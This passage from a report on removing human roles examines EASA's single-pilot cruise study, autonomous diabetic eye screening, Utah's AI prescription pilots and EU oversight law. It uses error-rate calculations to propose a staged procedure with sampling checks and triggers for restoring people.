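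### One pilot at the controls

European rules require two pilots on jet airliners. Aircraft manufacturers have proposed letting one pilot fly alone during the cruise, the long middle part of a flight, while the other sleeps. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned a study of whether this could be as safe as the present arrangement, and published the final reports in June 2025.

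One pilot may already nap in the cockpit for up to 45 minutes while the other flies. Under the proposal, one pilot would leave the cockpit for two to two and a half hours.

In *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025) combine the study's literature reviews, interviews with industry, a large survey of pilots and two flight-simulator experiments. Extended minimum-crew operations (eMCOs) are the cruise proposal, while in single-pilot operations (SiPOs) one pilot would fly the whole way. The researchers went through the events that can occur in cruise, from a fuel leak to an unruly passenger, and asked what the second pilot does in each.

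The most common answer was cross-checking, in which each pilot looks for mistakes in the other's decisions and actions. During one simulated medical emergency, a pilot flying alone chose the wrong airport to divert to. The mistake went uncorrected until the resting pilot returned and they reviewed the decision together. This is only one error, and the study doesn't show how often two pilots would have made it. A computer could check predictable tasks, such as entering an altitude, but Rutten and colleagues found no technology that could check every decision.

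The second pilot also notices if the first becomes ill. In an older simulation that the study cites, pilots took between 30 seconds and four minutes, and 90 seconds on average, to detect that a colleague was subtly incapacitated. They could see sweating, closing eyes or odd behaviour, and ask what was wrong. A computer that monitors for strange inputs would have little evidence during the cruise, because a healthy pilot may not touch anything for long periods. Cabin crew could look in every 15 minutes, but they would probably notice a problem later than a second pilot would, and cargo flights have no cabin crew.

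*Report on the preliminary safety risk identification for SiPOs* (Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck, 2025) cites American data on pilots who became incapacitated in flight between 1980 and 1989. This happened 51 times on scheduled airline flights, and each time the other pilot recovered the aircraft safely. In another 32 cases, on charter and similar flights, 32 people died, all of them on flights with a single pilot. The contrast strongly suggests that the second pilot made a difference. But charter aircraft of the 1980s had much less automation than a modern airliner, which can hold its course while someone wakes the second pilot. The figures are therefore much better evidence against flying with only one pilot on board than against letting a second pilot sleep nearby.

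A second pilot who has to be woken can't help as quickly as one already in the cockpit. People can be groggy for up to 35 minutes after waking, and the proposed procedure would keep the pilot away from the controls until this wears off. Most participants in one of the experiments found that rule hard to follow, and several thought it unrealistic in an emergency. If the cabin suddenly lost pressure at 35,000 feet, the sleeping pilot might have only 15 seconds to wake up, understand the problem and put on a mask.

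The pilot left alone might also be very tired. In the other experiment, four-fifths of the crews reported high fatigue during the time alone, and several pilots thought they had briefly fallen asleep. Healthy pilots go a little over two hours between toilet visits, but a pilot alone in the cockpit cannot leave. A co-pilot stays in the cockpit while the captain goes to the toilet, though no list of a co-pilot's duties would include this.

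EASA concluded that, with present cockpits, equal safety "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated". This doesn't mean the proposal is dangerous, because EASA would have reached the same conclusion if one pilot were as safe as two but there was too little evidence to prove it. One of the experiments had few participants, and the manufacturers had not given the researchers details of the systems that would help a lone pilot, so the researchers could not judge how well the systems would work. Some results were encouraging. Crews handled an engine fire as well after an interrupted rest as they did normally, although the resting pilot was already awake and in the cockpit when the fire began.

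EASA put the burden of proof on those who want the change, in line with Chesterton's fence. That seems reasonable here, because a mistake could kill hundreds of people and waiting may cost little. Rutten and colleagues expected no economic benefit from the proposal unless regulators also let pilots work longer hours. Manufacturers would presumably disagree, since one aim was to put fewer pilots on long-haul flights.

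EASA now plans to develop the new technology for cockpits with two pilots, which would allow a test much like shadow operation. An airline could install a system that monitors the pilots' health and, before relying on it, check whether it detects a problem as quickly as the other pilot does.

### The flight engineer

Airlines have removed people from the cockpit before. Many early jets, including the Boeing 727 and 747, carried a flight engineer, who managed the fuel, electrical and hydraulic systems from a separate panel. Manufacturers then automated much of that work and moved the remaining controls within the pilots' reach. American pilots' unions objected that a third person helped with the workload and watched for other aircraft. In 1981 President Reagan appointed a task force led by John McLucas, a former head of the Federal Aviation Administration, to settle the dispute. It reported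 that July that safety did not justify requiring a third crew member on the new generation of airliners.

The task force had evidence that EASA lacks. Airlines had been flying the DC-9 and the Boeing 737 with two pilots since the 1960s, so the task force could compare years of accident records from jets with and without a flight engineer. These comparisons are imperfect because the two groups of aircraft differed in age, size and routes, but they covered millions of real flights.

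Removing the flight engineer left two pilots, who could still check each other's work and take over if one fell ill. Removing one of those pilots would leave nobody to do either. The successful removal of the flight engineer is therefore weak evidence that airlines can safely remove a pilot.

### Eye screening without a specialist

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels at the back of the eye, and people can lose their sight if the damage isn't treated in time. A specialist normally looks for it, in person or in photographs. In a trial published in 2018, an AI system examined the photographs on its own and decided whether each patient should see a specialist. Sánchez reports that 900 people with diabetes took part. The system correctly identified 87.2% of those with disease severe enough to need referral and 90.7% of those without it.

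The US Food and Drug Administration agreed in advance on the results the system had to beat (85% and 82.5%), and authorised it in 2018. Staff at an ordinary clinic can take the photographs and act on the system's answer without waiting for a specialist to read them.

Suppose a clinic screens 1,000 patients, of whom 200 need a referral. At those rates the system would refer about 174 of the 200, miss 26, and refer about 74 other people unnecessarily. That might make care worse if all 1,000 patients would otherwise have seen a good specialist, but it would be a great improvement if most would have had no examination, as often happens with diabetic patients.

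The trial measured the AI's accuracy against an expert reading of more detailed images and did not compare these alternatives. It therefore doesn't show what patients lose when no specialist reads their photographs. A specialist might notice signs of glaucoma, for example, which the system doesn't look for.

However, the removal is limited to one question about one group of patients, and the system gives no result if the photographs are too poor. A person still takes the photographs, and a specialist still examines everyone the system refers, so a false alarm leads to an unnecessary appointment and some worry. The main danger is a missed case, which no specialist will see until the next screening unless the patient notices a problem first.

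### Prescriptions in Utah

Utah is removing doctors' review in steps while real patients use the services. State law lets Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy suspend certain rules for a company's trial. In January 2026 the office allowed Doctronic to use AI to renew prescriptions, and in October it allowed Nolla Health to use AI to write new prescriptions for acne treatments.

Nolla's AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, describes three stages of review. For the first 100 patients, a doctor approves every prescription before it goes out. For the next 400, a doctor checks each decision afterwards. After that, doctors check only a weekly sample. In this report's terms, the doctor starts in the loop, but after the first 100 patients can only correct later treatment and no longer decides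 whether a prescription goes out.

The first two stages' ability to detect errors depends on how common the errors are. The table gives the chance that at least one patient will receive a seriously wrong prescription in each period.

| True rate of serious errors | At least one in the first 100 patients | At least one in the first 500 patients |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 99% | Almost 100% |
| 1 in 100 | 63% | 99% |
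| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 39% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 5% |

The first 100 patients are enough to reveal a plainly bad system, and 500 are enough to reveal one that makes a serious error in one of every hundred prescriptions. Neither sample is large enough to measure rarer errors reliably. After 500 patients without a serious error, the true rate of serious errors could still be about one in 170, by the earlier calculation for rare failures.

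These figures also hold only if the doctor recognises every error. If the doctor catches only 60%, the chance of finding a 1-in-100 problem within the first 100 patients falls from 63% to 45%. A doctor who sees only what the patient told the AI may not know that the patient left something out. Some side effects also take weeks to appear, so if 500 people signed up in the first few days, the review could end before any of them reported one, such as a rash.

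This may well be enough for acne creams. Most mistakes would cause irritation or leave the acne untreated, and the short list of drugs rules out the most dangerous ones. The same thresholds would be far too low for a drug that can kill one patient in 1,000 if a doctor prescribes it carelessly.

The weekly sample matters more over time, especially if Nolla changes its software. Suppose 1,000 people a week use the service and doctors check 20 of them (invented figures). If an update starts causing errors in 1% of cases, the doctors have about an 18% chance of seeing one in a given week. On average, they would find the first error after five or six weeks, and by then about 55 patients would have received a wrong prescription.

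Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the pilot's first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the doctors who reviewed those recommendations agreed with 91% of them. When the first doctor wanted more information, a second doctor looked at the case. In 97% of cases, at least one of the two considered the renewal appropriate.

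The 97% approval rate is less reassuring than it sounds because a second doctor saw only the cases the first had questioned, so the second opinion could only raise the rate. The second doctor might also have questioned some of the renewals the first accepted. A fairer check would also send a random sample of the accepted cases to another doctor. The reviewers worked for Doctronic, too, though the state has begun an independent review.

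The doctors disagreed with the AI's refusals more often than with its approvals. They considered it overly cautious in 31% of the cases it refused to renew and passed to a doctor. Doctronic says it can adjust the system to approve more. That could help patients, but the doctors would not have reviewed the adjusted system, so the company should restart at least part of the count.

Sources differ on Doctronic's review thresholds. Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) says doctors would review the first 250 prescriptions in each class of drug. Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* says they would review the first 250 patients immediately and the next 1,000 afterwards. Counting by drug class is safer, because 250 successful renewals of blood-pressure tablets reveal little about psychiatric drugs. After seven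 months, doctors were still reviewing every case.

Utah's medical licensing board learned of the Doctronic trial only after it had started, and in April the board called on the state to suspend the trial. The state refused, but set up a joint working group with the board. The dispute arose while the process still included a doctor, which suggests that a company planning to remove people should talk to those who know the work before the first stage begins.

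The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) lasts for 12 months, makes Nolla fully responsible for monitoring its system, and forbids it to use its terms of service to escape liability for harm the AI causes. This gives Nolla a further reason to be careful, because if it removes a doctor who was preventing expensive mistakes, it may have to pay for at least some of them.

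### Removing a role in stages

None of these cases provides a complete model, but together they suggest a procedure for an organisation that wants to remove a role.

1. **Record what the person contributes.** Ask them, watch them work and log their overrides with the outcomes. EASA's study did something similar by going through each event that could happen in cruise.
2. **Test the process without them.** Use shadow operation first, then random assignment if the law and the risks allow it. Decide beforehand what result would count as a failure, as the MASAI researchers did.
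3. **Remove the person from a limited class of cases.** Choose cases in which errors are cheap and easy to reverse, such as small claims or acne creams.
4. **Keep checking a random sample.** Include cases in which the machine is confident, since nobody else will look at those.
5. **Set a trigger for going back.** Write down how many errors will bring the person back, and who has the authority to do it.
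6. **Keep the ability to restore the role.** Someone must still know how to do the work, and still have the access and equipment to do it.

A trigger for bringing people back should catch real problems without causing too many false alarms. Suppose an insurer removes clerks from 20,000 small claims a month and has them check a random 500. It expects the software to get 1% wrong, or about five claims in the sample. If it brings the clerks back whenever they find 11 or more errors, it will do so needlessly about one month in 75. If the true error rate doubles, the clerks have about a 42% chance of being brought back in any given month and an 80% chance within three months. If the rate triples, the chance is almost 90% in the first month. A lower trigger would catch problems sooner but cause more false alarms, which managers might learn to ignore.

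The checking can also preserve skill. If the clerks assess each sampled claim before seeing the software's answer, they get practice and the insurer gets an independent check. At ten minutes each, though, 500 claims a month take only about 83 hours. That would be enough to give one clerk half-time practice, or five clerks about two days each a month, but not enough for a large department. The insurer would need another source of trained people if it ever had to restore its full staff.

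At 10 per review, the sample costs 5,000 a month, while reviewing every claim would cost 200,000. The checking therefore uses up only 2.5% of the saving. The larger expense usually comes earlier, during the test, when the organisation pays for both the software and the people.

Delay can harm people as well as budgets. MASAI began enrolling women in April 2021, and its main result appeared in January 2026. If the AI caused the difference in detection, using it in the standard group too would have helped radiologists find about 76 more cancers at screening. Nobody knew that when the trial began, and the new process could have turned out worse. But a hospital that demands another five-year trial for every new version of the software will deny many patients something that already works. Requiring a long trial for the first removal and a shorter comparison for each upgrade would make more sense,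 unless the upgrade changes which cases people see.

Removing people in stages isn't always safer. A half-automated cockpit can be harder to supervise than either a simple or a fully automatic one, so each step needs its own test. An organisation that could easily refill the role, like the hotel with the doorman, could skip most of these steps.

### What the law requires

European law has two well-known rules about human involvement. One is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018 and restricts purely automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects, such as refusing a loan. These decisions are allowed if a contract requires them, a law authorises them or the person gives explicit consent. Where the decision relies on a contract or consent, the person can still ask for a human to intervene and can contest the decision.

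Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of "high-risk" AI to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The people responsible must be able to understand its limits, watch for faults, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop it. Baum and Laux argue that this requirement differs from Article 22's. A person who can only correct the system may satisfy Article 14, but only if they are prepared and able to intervene.

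Article 14 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but that year EU lawmakers agreed to postpone it to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The high-risk list includes pricing for life and health insurance but not claims for spoiled food, so many clerks work with systems that Article 14 will not cover.

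Neither article requires an organisation to measure what the person adds. Article 14 comes closer, because it is hard to show that oversight is effective without checking whether the overseer catches errors. But a developer could try to comply by pointing to a clear display, a stop button and a training manual, without showing that anyone intervenes successfully. Green's criticism of oversight policies suggests that such oversight could easily exist in name only.

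Article 22 may even discourage companies from measuring what people contribute to decisions. Baum and Laux cite a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA in which the EU's highest court held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision when lenders rely heavily on the score. A bank that found its loan officers followed the score in 999 cases out of 1,000 would learn something useful about their contribution, but it would also produce evidence that a machine was making its decisions. A regulator could reduce this problem by requiring all lenders to report such figures, so that no bank would benefit from not measuring.

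Aviation law is stricter. Manufacturers must show EASA that a flight with one pilot would be as safe as a flight with two, not just that the lone pilot has good displays and training. This requires comparing the process with and without the second pilot.
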